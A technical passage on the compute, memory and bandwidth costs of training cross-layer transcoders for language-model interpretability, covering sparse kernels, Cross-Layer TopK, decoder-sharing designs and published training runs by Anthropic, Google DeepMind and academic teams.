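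A reasonable compromise is to keep a rolling buffer of recent tokens, draw from it at random and top it up with new ones. Lindsey and colleagues recommend a buffer of at least a million tokens. For Llama 3.2 1B, a million tokens take 131 GB, which fits in a large server's main memory. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that partial shuffles work as well as full ones. Lieberum and colleagues, who shuffled in buckets of about a million activations, had the same impression but did not check it systematically.

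Zhuo and colleagues used a smaller pool of 163,840 tokens for Qwen3-8B-Base. At 2 bytes per number, the pool takes about 97 GB, compared with 1.9 PB to store activations for their full run of 3.2 billion tokens. To keep the pool varied, they took at most 512 random tokens from each text, so a full pool contains tokens from at least 320 texts. A batch of 8,192 tokens then contains, on average, at most 26 tokens from any one text.

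Discarding the other tokens wastes compute, because the language model still has to process them. If the texts were 4,096 tokens long, the model would process eight tokens for every one kept, and collecting activations would take about 23% as much compute as dense CLT training, instead of 3%.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote a training library that has no buffer. According to Lindsey and colleagues, it uses each layer's activations as the language model produces them. This saves memory and keeps the code simple, but prevents shuffling.

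### Fitting the weights in memory

Training a CLT requires training all its layers together, because they share features and no layer has its own loss. All the weights and the optimizer state must therefore be in memory at once.

The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients, known as momentum, and another of their squares. Lindsey and colleagues found that the weights can be stored in 16 bits without much loss of performance. Training becomes unstable, however, unless the averages are stored in 32 bits and stochastic rounding is used. Stochastic rounding goes up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so that many tiny updates add up correctly on average. Each weight then takes 10 bytes, 2 for itself and 4 for each average.

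An H100 has 80 GB of memory. The table shows the minimum number of H100s needed to hold each of the two CLTs in Anthropic's estimates, which have 67 billion and 403 billion weights.

| | Bytes per weight | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Adam averages | 10 | 668 GB, 9 chips | 4.0 TB, 51 chips |
| 32-bit, no momentum | 6 | 401 GB, 6 chips | 2.4 TB, 31 chips |
| 8-bit Adam averages | 4 | 267 GB, 4 chips | 1.6 TB, 21 chips |

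These minimums are too low in practice. Storing a 16-bit gradient adds 2 bytes per weight, which raises the first row to 11 and 61 chips. The chips also need space for intermediate results. With 2 million features and a batch of 4,096 tokens, the feature activations alone take 16 GB if the program stores the zeros.

By contrast, a PLT for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with an equal share of the 2 million features, needs only 3.5 GB of memory at 10 bytes per weight. A single good graphics card could train the PLTs for all 26 layers in turn.

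Dropping momentum halves the memory for the averages, because the first average is then just the current gradient and does not need to be stored. Lindsey and colleagues had some success with this but were still evaluating it. McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide stronger evidence, having set the momentum parameter to zero for all of Gemma Scope 2, including its CLTs. The evidence for 8-bit averages is weaker, since Lindsey and colleagues report only that they work in some cases.

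Dropping momentum from Adam can let a CLT fit on one machine, which typically has eight chips and 640 GB of memory. Including gradients, the CLT for Gemma 2 2B takes 802 GB with ordinary Adam and 535 GB without momentum. Training it without momentum could therefore keep all network traffic inside one machine, where connections are much faster than between machines.

For the hypothetical 80-layer model with 10 million features, the weights and averages take up 34 TB, which would fill the memory of at least 425 H100s. A machine with eight H100s can hold less than 2% of that.

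When memory is limited, a team can split each batch into micro-batches, process them one after another, and add up the gradients before updating the weights. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with about 1.5 million features for Llama 3.2 1B on eight 80 GB chips, using four micro-batches of 512 tokens for each update. Lindsey and colleagues warn that making micro-batches too small leaves the chips underused.

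A chip has to fetch each weight from its memory for every micro-batch, however few tokens are in it. An H100 reads about 3.35 TB a second, and in the time it takes to read one 2-byte weight, it could do about 600 FLOPs. A forward pass needs only two FLOPs per weight for each token, so with fewer than about 300 tokens in a micro-batch, the chip spends more time fetching weights than multiplying by them.

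Updating the weights also takes longer than its few FLOPs would require, because the optimizer reads and rewrites all 10 bytes for every weight. In the run by Draye and colleagues, each chip holds about 3.4 billion weights by their count. Under the 10-byte recipe, an update moves nearly 70 GB within each chip and takes at least 20 milliseconds. The forward and backward passes for 2,048 tokens take about 84 milliseconds at half of peak speed, so the update would make each step about a quarter longer. With 32,768 tokens per update, as in the runs by Zhuo and colleagues, it would add only about 1.5%.

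### Splitting by feature or by data

The simplest way to use several chips is data parallelism. Each chip holds a complete copy of the network and processes different tokens, and an all-reduce then combines the gradients so that every copy makes the same update. This works for small CLTs, such as one for GPT-2 with 24,576 features in each of the 12 layers. That CLT has about 1.7 billion weights and takes 17 GB at 10 bytes per weight, so each chip can easily hold a copy. The CLT for Gemma 2 2B takes 668 GB, which is too large for this method.

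Even with unlimited memory, data parallelism would send far more data over the network. It combines one gradient for every weight, while splitting by feature combines one predicted number per layer, token and dimension of the stream. For a batch of $B$ tokens, the ratio between the two is

$$\frac{Nd(L+3)/2}{BLd} = \frac{N(L+3)}{2BL}$$

For Gemma 2 2B, with 2 million features and 4,096 tokens per batch, data parallelism combines 134 GB of gradients in each update. Splitting by feature instead combines 0.5 GB of predictions, about 270 times less. The two amounts would be equal with a batch of 1.1 million tokens.

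Google DeepMind's teams reached the same conclusion in practice. Lieberum and colleagues recommend using as little data parallelism as possible, because combining the full gradients across devices takes a lot of network traffic. They made an exception for their smallest autoencoders, which finished each update before new activations arrived. McDougall and colleagues also kept data parallelism to a minimum and split the decoder weights of their multi-layer networks over many devices.

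Some hybrid methods store only part of the network on each chip and fetch the other parts when needed. Draye and colleagues found that one of these, fully sharded data parallelism, is a poor fit for CLTs because it still runs out of memory at larger sizes. Lindsey and colleagues note that dividing a CLT by layer soon causes problems, since its features connect different layers.

A drawback of splitting by feature is that every chip needs the activations of every token in the batch, whereas with data parallelism each chip needs only its own portion. In EleutherAI's library, each chip runs the language model on different text and then shares the results through an all-gather, in which every chip receives all the others' data without summing it. This avoids processing the same text on every chip, but the activations still have to cross the network.

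### Why a CLT needs more bandwidth

Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT and a PLT use the same number of FLOPs per chip, but the CLT needs $L$ times the network bandwidth. They fill a fixed share of each chip's memory with weights, and a chip does six FLOPs per weight per token for either transcoder, so the FLOPs per chip are equal. The CLT's total compute is much higher because it has more weights and therefore occupies more chips.

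Traffic per chip is higher for a CLT than for a PLT. A chip working on a PLT receives the input and output of one layer, $2d$ numbers per token, and helps add up a prediction of $d$ numbers. A chip working on a CLT receives $2Ld$ numbers per token and helps add up $Ld$, because its features can write to many layers. In practice the gap can be larger, since a PLT that fits on one chip needs no all-reduce.

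How much this slows training depends on the speed of the network. In a common form of all-reduce, the chips form a ring and pass partial sums around it. *Folding Tensor and Sequence Parallelism for Memory-Efficient Transformer Training & Inference* (2026) gives the traffic per chip as $2M(D-1)/D$ for a message of size $M$ and $D$ chips. With many chips, this is nearly twice the message size, or about $4Ld$ bytes per token at 2 bytes per number.

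At 10 bytes each, 4 billion weights take up half of a chip's memory. If each chip holds that many and runs at half its peak speed, it needs 48 microseconds of arithmetic per token. The next table compares this with the time for the all-reduce over a 50 GB-per-second connection, a typical speed between machines in a modern cluster.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Hypothetical 80-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
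| All-reduce traffic per chip and token | 0.24 MB | 0.60 MB | 2.6 MB |
| Network time | 5 µs | 12 µs | 52 µs |
| Arithmetic time | 48 µs | 48 µs | 48 µs |

Arithmetic still takes longer than network traffic for the two Gemma models, but the traffic takes slightly longer for the 80-layer model. Adding chips would not help there, because each chip's traffic per token stays nearly the same. If the stored activations arrive over the same connection, they double the traffic. On a slower network, at 12.5 GB a second, the all-reduce for Gemma 2 9B would take as long as the arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues warn that inadequate bandwidth between machines can severely slow training. A program can hide some of the delay by sending one batch's results while it computes the next.

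Zhuo and colleagues measured communication time on 128 GPUs. Their baseline for Qwen3-8B-Base, with both encoder and decoder split by feature, took 1.025 seconds per step, including 0.224 seconds (22%) of communication. The calculation above gives 20% for Gemma 2 9B, which has nearly the same $Ld$, though the close match is partly luck because the two setups differ.

The other 0.8 seconds covers arithmetic and access to the chips' own memory. When Zhuo and colleagues divided the decoder differently and exchanged only the active features, this part fell to 0.451 seconds, even though the chips still did the full dense multiplications. Much of the original time was therefore probably spent moving data within the chips. Sparse kernels also reduce the arithmetic, which Ameisen and colleagues expect would make the network more likely to be the bottleneck.

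## Methods that make training cheaper

Most of the multiplications in dense CLT training are by zero. If 235 of the 2 million features in the CLT for Gemma 2 2B are active on a token, only about one in 8,500 of the decoder's multiplications affects the prediction. Sparse kernels, which skip the rest, are the best-tested way to cut training compute. Researchers have also tried designs with fewer decoder weights and better starting points for training, but there is less evidence that these reduce compute.

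### Sparse kernels

The decoder uses most of the training compute because it holds most of the weights. At 26 layers, it holds 93% of them and so accounts for 93% of the compute under the six-FLOP rule.

A sparse kernel treats the decoder as a table with one row per feature. It takes a list of the active features, reads only their rows, multiplies each row by the feature's activity and adds up the results. If only features 12 and 9,041 are active, with activities of 2 and 0.5, the prediction is twice row 12 plus half of row 9,041. In a CLT, a row contains a feature's decoder vectors for its own layer and every later one, so one lookup retrieves them all.

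The backward pass can skip inactive features too. A feature with an activity of zero adds nothing to the prediction, so slightly changing its decoder vectors would not change the loss. Slightly changing its encoder vector would not either, unless the feature was very close to becoming active. Only the encoder's forward pass has to stay dense, because the program must compute every feature's input to find out which features are active.

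If the decoder's compute becomes negligible and the encoder's stays the same, total compute falls by a factor of $(L+3)/2$, or roughly $L/2$. The exact factor is 14.5 for Gemma 2 2B and 41.5 for the hypothetical 80-layer model. A sparse backward pass in the encoder would allow a larger reduction.

Sparse kernels save more as depth increases, so they also change how compute scales. McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that, with a variant of the kernels Leo Gao wrote for OpenAI's autoencoders, compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. With a fixed number of features per layer, doubling the depth would then roughly double the compute instead of multiplying it by 3.8. They give no timings, and the number of weights still grows quadratically, so sparse kernels help little when memory is the limit.

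EleutherAI timed several kernels, and Lindsey and colleagues published the results. The test used about a million tokens, 524,288 features, 128 active features per token and decoder vectors of length 2,048.

| Implementation | Forward pass | Backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch sparse multiplication, COO format | 8.35 s | not given |
| PyTorch embedding_bag | 1.87 s | not given |
| PyTorch sparse multiplication, CSR format | 0.87 s | 1.96 s |
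| OpenAI's kernel | 0.84 s | 3.62 s |
| Meta's xformers kernel | 0.84 s | 1.81 s |

COO and CSR are two ways of listing the non-zero entries of a table, and COO took almost ten times as long as CSR. Meta's kernel was the fastest overall, but Lindsey and colleagues recommend PyTorch with CSR for most uses. This combination takes only 7% longer than Meta's kernel over both passes and works better when the number of active features varies between tokens.

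In the forward pass, the OpenAI and Meta kernels read the rows they needed at about 95% of the chip's maximum read speed, so better code could hardly make them faster. This limit also makes the gain in time much smaller than the gain in FLOPs, because a sparse kernel has to fetch rows again for each token, while a dense kernel fetches a row once and uses it for many tokens. In EleutherAI's test, dense multiplication would take 4,096 times as many FLOPs as sparse multiplication, or about 4.5 seconds of arithmetic on an H100 at half of peak speed. Reading the rows for the sparse version, about 550 GB at 2 bytes per number, would take 0.16 seconds, so the sparse version would be nearly 30 times as fast.

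Dense multiplication is faster than sparse decoding when too many features are active. Draye and colleagues measured the break-even point for a CLT on a model of width 2,048, with dictionaries of 8, 16 and 32 times the width in each layer. Sparse decoding was faster below about 20, 50 and 100 active features per token (apparently counted per layer), which is between 0.12% and 0.15% of a layer's features in all three cases. The break-even point rises with dictionary size because a dense kernel processes every feature, while a sparse kernel processes only the active ones. They used PyTorch's embedding_bag, which took more than twice as long as the best kernels in EleutherAI's forward test, so a faster kernel should raise the break-even points.

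### Why the activation function matters

JumpReLU, which Anthropic used for its CLTs, is poorly suited to sparse kernels. The number of features above their thresholds varies from token to token, so the program has to pad the shorter lists of active features or handle lists of different lengths. The number of active features is also high at the start of training and falls as the sparsity penalty takes effect. Draye and colleagues therefore start with dense decoding, monitor this number, and switch automatically to sparse kernels once it drops below the break-even point.

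In their Llama 3.2 1B run, the number fell below the break-even of about 100 roughly a third of the way through training. Even if the remaining two thirds took no time, the run would be at most about three times as fast.

A kernel that processes only active features would also drop part of the training signal for JumpReLU features. A JumpReLU feature jumps from zero to a positive value at its threshold, so the threshold has no usable gradient. Training instead uses an approximation, the straight-through estimator, which also assigns gradients to features just below their thresholds. The kernel would skip these features because they are inactive. It is unclear whether this would matter in practice.

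TopK avoids these problems by keeping the $k$ most active features and setting the rest to zero, so every list has the same known length. The team can also choose the number of active features directly, without the repeated runs that JumpReLU may need. However, the program must find the top features for every token, which takes extra time.

### Exchanging only the active features

Sparsity can also reduce network traffic. When a CLT's features are split across chips, the chips use an all-reduce to add up their full predictions. For 4,096 tokens of Gemma 2 2B, the predictions contain 4,096 × 26 × 2,304 numbers, or about 490 MB at 2 bytes each. A list of the active features for the same tokens, at 235 per token, takes up about 6 MB, with 2 bytes for each feature's activity and 4 for its number.

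To benefit from this, the team has to divide the decoder differently. Each chip still holds the encoder vectors of its own features, but it now also holds a slice of every feature's decoder vectors. With 16 chips, each slice covers 144 of the 2,304 numbers in the residual stream. A training step then works as follows:

1. Each chip computes the activities of its own features and picks out the candidates for the active list.
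2. The chips exchange their candidates, so that all of them have the full list of active features.
3. Each chip computes its 144 numbers of the predicted MLP output at every layer and compares them with the same 144 numbers of the real output.
4. In the backward pass, the chips exchange gradients for the active features only, and each updates its own weights.

The squared error is a sum of separate terms, one for each output value, so no chip needs the others' predictions. Each chip needs the full MLP inputs to run its encoder but only its own slice of the real MLP outputs, which nearly halves the stored data it receives.

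EleutherAI tested this arrangement on four A40 chips in one machine, with 524,288 features and 64 active per token. Training ran at 47.8% of the chips' theoretical speed, compared with 40% when they split the decoder by feature. The chips had fast connections to each other, so the gain of about 20% should be larger between machines. A quicker method of finding the top features raised the figure to 53.8%. Replacing TopK with Groupmax, which divides the features into groups and keeps the most active one in each, raised it to 65.3%. Selecting features therefore takes a noticeable share of the time once the decoding is sparse.

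Google DeepMind's sparse decoder, which Lindsey and colleagues also describe, reduces arithmetic but still splits the decoder by feature, so it doesn't reduce the network traffic from summing full predictions across chips. DeepMind wrote it in JAX, a programming library that works best with fixed-size arrays, so each chip selects the same number of active features from its own share. Features therefore compete for selection only with others on the same chip, and the team was unsure whether this harms large CLTs. They also found that approximate selection gave good results, even though it finds only 70–95% of the true top features.

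### Cross-Layer TopK

Zhuo and colleagues published the most detailed test of these ideas on a CLT in November 2026. They combined sparse decoding with Cross-Layer TopK, a new way of choosing the active features. Ordinary TopK keeps the same number of features in every layer, although some layers are much harder to reproduce than others. Cross-Layer TopK pools the features of all the layers and keeps the highest-scoring ones for each token. The score measures how much a feature would write in total, and is calculated by multiplying the feature's activity by the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. They kept 360 features per token across the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, an average of ten per layer.

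They timed a training step on 128 GPUs with 8,192 tokens:

| Method | Step | Computation and memory access | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder split by feature | 1.025 s | 0.800 s | 0.224 s |
| Active features exchanged, dense decoding | 0.552 s | 0.451 s | 0.101 s |
| Active features exchanged, simple sparse kernel | 0.436 s | 0.334 s | 0.102 s |
| Active features exchanged, embedding_bag | 0.355 s | 0.281 s | 0.074 s |

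The simple kernel copies the active rows into temporary storage before adding them up. The embedding_bag kernel reads, scales and adds them in a single operation, and makes the whole step 2.9 times as fast as the original. Dividing the decoder differently alone saves nearly half of the original time. Zhuo and colleagues calculate that this change reduces each chip's memory traffic for decoding by a factor of 2.2.

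A speedup of 2.9 is far below $L/2$, which is 18 for this model. By their formulas, which count two decodings per step and only four FLOPs per encoder weight, sparse decoding reduces FLOPs by a factor of 56, but the time for computation and memory access falls only by a factor of 2.8. Decoder arithmetic is clearly no longer the bottleneck. Most of the remaining time probably goes to the dense encoder, feature selection and data movement.

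Communication also falls much less than it would if the chips exchanged only the features they finally keep. To find the exact top 360 features for each token, every chip first sends the scores of its own top 360. If all 128 chips share one CLT, they exchange 46,080 scores per token, or about 755 MB per step at 2 bytes per score, compared with 2.4 GB for full predictions. Approximate selection like DeepMind's might reduce this.

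A 2.9-fold speedup would reduce Anthropic's estimate for Gemma 2 2B from 210 H100-hours to about 72. The full 14.5-fold speedup would reduce it to about 14, but no published timing of a full CLT training step comes close to that speedup. Zhuo and colleagues start with 3,600 active features per token and reduce this to 360 over about the first quarter of the run, so the early steps are probably slower than the ones they timed.

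The new method also does better on quality. All the CLTs in the next table have 32,768 features per layer. The error is the share of the variation in the MLP outputs that the CLT does not reproduce, averaged over layers. BatchTopK fixes the total number of active features for a batch and lets the number per token vary.

| Method | Active features per token, summed over layers | Error | Replacement score |
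|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 |
| Ordinary TopK, per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 |

Cross-Layer TopK activates most of its features in the layers that are hard to reconstruct. It activates 12 to 14 features in most layers from 10 to 22, but fewer than one, on average, in the last layer. Compared with ordinary TopK, this reduces the error in 27 layers and raises it in the last nine.

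The overall improvement in reconstruction over ordinary TopK is small. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features reduces the error by about 11%, and at that rate a dictionary about 14% larger would give the same improvement. The replacement score rose from 0.577 to 0.617 on 100 prompts. This gain matters more for attribution graphs, because less of the influence starts at error nodes.

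The comparison with JumpReLU is harder to interpret because better settings might have improved the JumpReLU run. Its target was 360 active features, but it stalled at 452, and 41% of its features were dead. Lindsey and colleagues found that JumpReLU performed best for their GPT-2 CLTs, although it needed more tuning than TopK. Tuning a large CLT takes a lot of compute, so a method that works without tuning has an advantage even if a perfectly tuned JumpReLU run would match it.

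BatchTopK may also perform better than these results suggest. Its error during training was 27.0%, slightly lower than Cross-Layer TopK's. To use it on a single prompt, researchers have to replace the batch-wide selection with a fixed threshold for each feature. Zhuo and colleagues' thresholds were too high, so only 289 features stayed active. The open-source library behind *Cross-Layer Coding*, distributed as *decode clt*, adds a step that rescales the thresholds in each layer until the number of active features matches the number in training. Its documentation recommends BatchTopK with this correction, which Zhuo and colleagues did not test.

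### Fewer decoder weights

Sparse kernels still keep every weight and its optimizer state in memory. Reducing the number of weights would save both memory and compute, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that a CLT's decoders contain a lot of redundancy.

Their main attempt to exploit this is the incremental CLT. In an ordinary CLT, layer 10 has a separate decoder for the features of each layer up to 10. In an incremental CLT it has only one, which features with the same number share. For example, feature 5 of layer 2 and feature 5 of layer 7 both write the same vector to layer 10. The program can therefore add up their activities first and decode the total once:

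$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell} \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} a^{\ell'}$$

The incremental CLT needs only as many weights and FLOPs as a set of PLTs with the same number of features. For GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, it has 12 decoder matrices instead of the 78 in a standard CLT. Intermediate results still take up more memory than with PLTs, because the program can't finish the backward pass for one layer and discard its activations before moving on to the next.

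Lindsey and colleagues compared the designs on GPT-2 by training each on 100 million tokens and measuring replacement scores on 260 prompts. To keep the number of weights roughly equal, they used 32,768 features per layer for the CLTs, 98,304 for the incremental CLTs and 131,072 for the PLTs. The ordinary CLTs generally did best. Incremental CLTs performed only about as well as PLTs, so sharing the decoders lost most of the benefit of writing to several layers. Adding a skip connection, a linear path from each MLP's input to its predicted output, raised the incremental CLTs to about the level of the ordinary CLTs.

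The incremental CLT reached that level with about 1.8 billion weights, against 2.3 billion for the CLT. This is only about a fifth fewer, and it needed three times as many features. With sparse kernels, the encoder's forward pass becomes a large part of the compute, and it grows with the number of features. An incremental CLT of equal quality could therefore take more compute to train than an ordinary one. The design makes most sense for a team that has to use dense arithmetic, and Lindsey and colleagues note that it saves FLOPs only in that case.

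They also tried letting each feature use one decoder vector for all the layers it writes to. This worked well only after they added adjustable offsets and scaling factors for each target layer. These adjustments require a separate decoding step for every layer, so the design saves weights but not dense FLOPs. It did no better than the incremental CLT on reconstruction or replacement score. The *decode clt* library offers both kinds of sharing, which, according to its documentation, can reduce the number of weights while maintaining performance. The documentation includes no measurements, and the GPT-2 results are less encouraging.

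Another option is to limit how many layers ahead a feature can write. If each feature in a CLT for Gemma 2 2B wrote only to its own layer and the next seven, features would average 6.9 decoder vectors instead of 13.5, and the CLT would have about 45% fewer weights. Lindsey and colleagues list this as an open question, along with reserving cross-layer decoders for certain layers or for a random subset of features.

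In Zhuo and colleagues' CLT, the last layers have very few active features of their own and depend heavily on features from earlier layers. A narrow limit of this kind would force the CLT to activate more features near the end of the model, and might bring back the duplicate features that CLTs are meant to remove. The narrowest workable limit depends on how many layers back the useful features lie.

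A low-rank design would keep all the connections but describe them with fewer numbers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, applied this idea to crosscoders. The weights of a crosscoder's decoder form a three-dimensional table, with one entry for each feature, layer and position in the residual stream. They compute each entry from three small matrices, one for the feature, one for the layer and one for the position:

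$$W_{j,i,\ell} = \text{Tr}\left(G^{(1)}_j \, G^{(2)}_i \, G^{(3)}_{\ell}\right)$$

Here $j$ is the position, $i$ the feature and $\ell$ the layer, and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. All features share the matrices for layers and positions, so training no longer has to learn the relation between layers separately for each feature. The encoder works the same way. The matrix sizes determine the total number of weights.

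The new design had as many weights as a standard crosscoder, but its reconstruction error was 25–50% lower on four small models. Training took up to 10% longer. Demou and colleagues used the shared structure to improve quality rather than save compute, but the result suggests that a smaller version might match the standard crosscoder. If it did, that would support the suspicion that much of a decoder is redundant.

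The crosscoder results may not carry over to CLTs. The experiments covered only eight layers and 16,384 features, and a crosscoder reads from all its layers at once, while a CLT feature reads from one. On Gemma 2 2B, the new crosscoder still had a higher error than separate sparse autoencoders (2.03 against 1.58), which means that much of the improvement came from fixing a weak baseline.

A simpler low-rank design for a CLT would give each feature a single decoder vector. One matrix for each pair of layers, shared by all features, would convert that vector for later layers. For Gemma 2 2B with 2 million features, the CLT would have about 11 billion weights instead of 67 billion. This would work only if most features change in the same way from layer to layer. Using one shared decoder vector per feature didn't match a full CLT, but that method could only rescale and shift the vectors, so its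 failure doesn't rule out this design.

### Starting from single-layer models

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept the full CLT design but first trained single-layer models, which are easier to train in parallel. They then used those models' weights, instead of random ones, as the starting point for the multi-layer models. They did this for both CLTs and crosscoders.

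Joining the single-layer models gave too many duplicates of concepts that persist through several layers. To avoid this, the method goes through the layers from first to last and chooses a set of features from each. It compares each chosen feature's decoder vector with the encoder vectors of features in later layers and marks the closest matches. When it reaches those layers, it skips the marked features and chooses others, so that the starting dictionary covers more concepts.

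The test for duplicates is imperfect because, in transcoders, the match between the two vectors also determines how strongly the earlier feature activates the later one. A close match can mean that the later feature repeats the earlier one, or that the earlier feature activates a different one, as when Dallas features activate Texas features. The procedure might therefore discard some useful features, though training could relearn them.

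More of the chosen features are active at once than should be in the finished model. McDougall and colleagues therefore start the target number of active features at the total across the single-layer models and lower it gradually over 50,000 steps. At 4,096 tokens per step, this phase uses about 205 million tokens.

McDougall and colleagues report that this method reduces training time, but they publish no timings or comparison with a random start. They measured how far the decoder vectors of one crosscoder moved during training, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity to the starting vectors fell but remained fairly high. They take this as a sign that the single-layer features were good approximations of what the crosscoder needed to learn. It could also mean that training stayed near its starting point and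 missed a better solution further away.

The evidence is weaker still for CLTs. A PLT feature has a decoder vector only for its own layer. In a 26-layer model, a CLT feature has an average of 13.5 decoder vectors, so 12.5 of them have no direct counterpart to start from. Training the PLTs also adds compute. For Gemma 2 2B, training a set of PLTs with 2 million features on the same number of tokens takes about 14% as much compute as dense CLT training. Google DeepMind was releasing single-layer models anyway, so it could reuse them without extra training. A team that wants only a CLT would save compute only if starting from PLTs shortened its main run by more than 14%, or by a larger share if sparse kernels had already reduced that run's compute.

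## What published training runs used

Few teams publish both the size of a CLT and the chip time it took to train. Anthropic trained the largest CLTs on record but doesn't report the hardware or hours used. The clearest account of both size and chip time comes from an academic team that used one machine with eight H100s.

### The runs

The table gives the largest CLT that each team reports for each model. Feature counts cover all layers, and dashes mark missing figures.

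| Model | Trained by | Layers | Features | Tokens | Hardware and time | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | Anthropic | 17 | 10 million | 3 billion | – | Same next token as the model on 50% of prompts |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | – | 30 million | 16 billion | – | 235 active features per token |
| Gemma 2 2B | Anthropic Fellows | 26 | 2.5 million | – | – | – |
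| Llama 3.2 1B | Anthropic Fellows | 16 | 524,000 | – | – | – |
| Gemma 3 270M and 1B | Google DeepMind | 18 and 26 | 512,000 | – | – | Targets of 50 and 150 active features |
| GPT-2 | Max Planck and Toronto | 12 | 295,000 | 209 million | 8 H100s, 5 h 04 min | 75% of variation reproduced |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Max Planck and Toronto | 16 | 1.05 million | 307 million | 8 H100s, 17 h 35 min | 75% of variation reproduced |
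| Eight models, up to Gemma 2 2B | MBZUAI | 12 to 36 | 147,000 to 958,000 | 1 billion each | A100s | Baselines for another method |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | ByteDance | 36 | 1.18 million | 3.2 billion | 128 GPUs in the timing test | 73% of variation reproduced |

The Anthropic Fellows programme supports researchers from outside the company, and its CLTs were released with circuit-tracer, the open-source library for making attribution graphs. Draye and colleagues did the runs from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the University of Toronto. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) did the MBZUAI runs for *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* because they needed CLTs to compare with their own method.

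Anthropic's CLT for Haiku has 12 times as many features as the largest CLT for an open model in the table. The results in the last column are hard to compare. For example, the Llama CLT and the Qwen CLT reproduce similar shares of the MLP outputs with about 360 active features per token each. (Draye and colleagues report 22.5 for the Llama CLT, which appears to be the average per layer.) But the Qwen CLT has a harder task, because it has to reproduce 36 layers rather than 16.

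The teams also made different choices about how long to train. During training, each feature was active an average of about 125,000 times for Haiku, 105,000 for the Llama run and 85,000 for GPT-2, but almost a million for Qwen. ByteDance may have trained the Qwen CLT for longer than necessary, or the other CLTs might have improved with more data. The models are too different to tell from the table.

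### Anthropic's largest runs

Ameisen and colleagues did not use sparse kernels, so the six-FLOP rule should describe their runs well. But the rule requires each model's width and depth, and Anthropic has not published either for Haiku.

The 18-layer research model has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT has 17 layers. With 10 million features and 3 billion tokens, the rule gives $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs per unit of model width, or one hour on an H100 at half its peak speed. If the model's width were 2,048, the run would have taken about 2,000 H100-hours.

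Outsiders can at best estimate the compute for Haiku's CLT by using another model's dimensions. Training a CLT with 30 million features on 16 billion tokens would take about 53,000 H100-hours for a model with the dimensions of Gemma 2 2B and 129,000 for one with those of Gemma 2 9B, but Haiku may be larger than both.

These figures cover only the largest run for each model. Ameisen and colleagues trained a range of sizes, starting at 300,000 features. The smaller runs add relatively little to the total, because a CLT with a third of the features, trained on a third of the tokens, takes a ninth of the compute.

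### How efficiently the Llama run used its chips

Draye and colleagues publish enough about their Llama 3.2 1B run to compare its arithmetic with its running time. The CLT has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, and the model's width is 2,048. The formula gives

$$P = 1{,}048{,}576 \times 2048 \times \frac{19}{2} \approx 2.0 \times 10^{10}, \qquad C = 6 \times P \times 3.07 \times 10^{8} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{19}$$

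This would take 21 H100-hours at half of peak speed. The run actually took 141 H100-hours (eight chips for 17 hours and 35 minutes). The chips could have done at most $5.1 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs in that time, so the run averaged about 7.4% of their peak speed.

The size of the CLT is uncertain. The paper's main text and configuration table give 65,536 features per layer, but its count of 27.4 billion weights is based on 98,304 per layer, or about 1.6 million in total. The weight count also leaves out the decoder from each layer to itself. With 98,304 features per layer, the efficiency would be about 11%.

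The true efficiency could also be lower than 7.4%, because the formula assumes dense arithmetic, which makes its FLOP count an upper bound. The library might have switched to sparse decoding about a third of the way through training, once few enough features were active. If it did, and the decoder's arithmetic was negligible from then on, the chips did about $1.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, or 3% of what they could have done.

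The all-reduce, the optimizer and the collection of activations take too little time to explain the gap. The machine took about 206 microseconds per token, and dense arithmetic at half of peak speed would account for 31 of them. The all-reduce would take well under one microsecond, because the eight chips are in one machine with fast links. The optimizer adds about 2 microseconds per token with batches of 8,192 tokens, as in the configuration table, and would add about 7 with batches of 2,048. Collecting the activations, if the reported time includes it, adds about 2% to the FLOPs.

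Waiting for data is a more likely cause. A disk can easily supply the 63 MB a second needed to read about 4 TB of compressed activations over the whole run. But the processor also has to decompress the data and convert it back to 16-bit numbers, and every chip needs every token. If each of the eight training processes prepared its own copy, the machine would have to produce about 5 GB a second. The other main possibility is inefficient GPU code, since a program that launches many small operations and stores large temporary arrays can leave the arithmetic units idle. Running evaluations and saving checkpoints also take time. Only a detailed profile of the run could separate these causes.

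The GPT-2 run was further from the 16-bit peak. It needed about $2.1 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs and took 41 H100-hours, an efficiency of 1.5%. The obvious explanation is that Draye and colleagues trained this CLT with 32-bit numbers. An H100's peak speed for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 67 trillion operations a second, a fifteenth of its 16-bit peak, and the run reached 22% of this 32-bit peak.

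Sparse networks can be trained efficiently. In EleutherAI's tests on four A40s, its library reached 40% to 65% of theoretical speed. Still, 50% is not a safe budgeting assumption for a team using existing code for the first time. Anthropic estimated 210 H100-hours for a CLT on Gemma 2 2B, but at the Llama run's 7.4% efficiency it would take about 1,400.

### Gemma Scope 2

The first Gemma Scope, released in 2024, consisted mainly of single-layer sparse autoencoders and had no CLTs. Its successor, released in December 2025, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, it required storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first release, and training more than a trillion weights.

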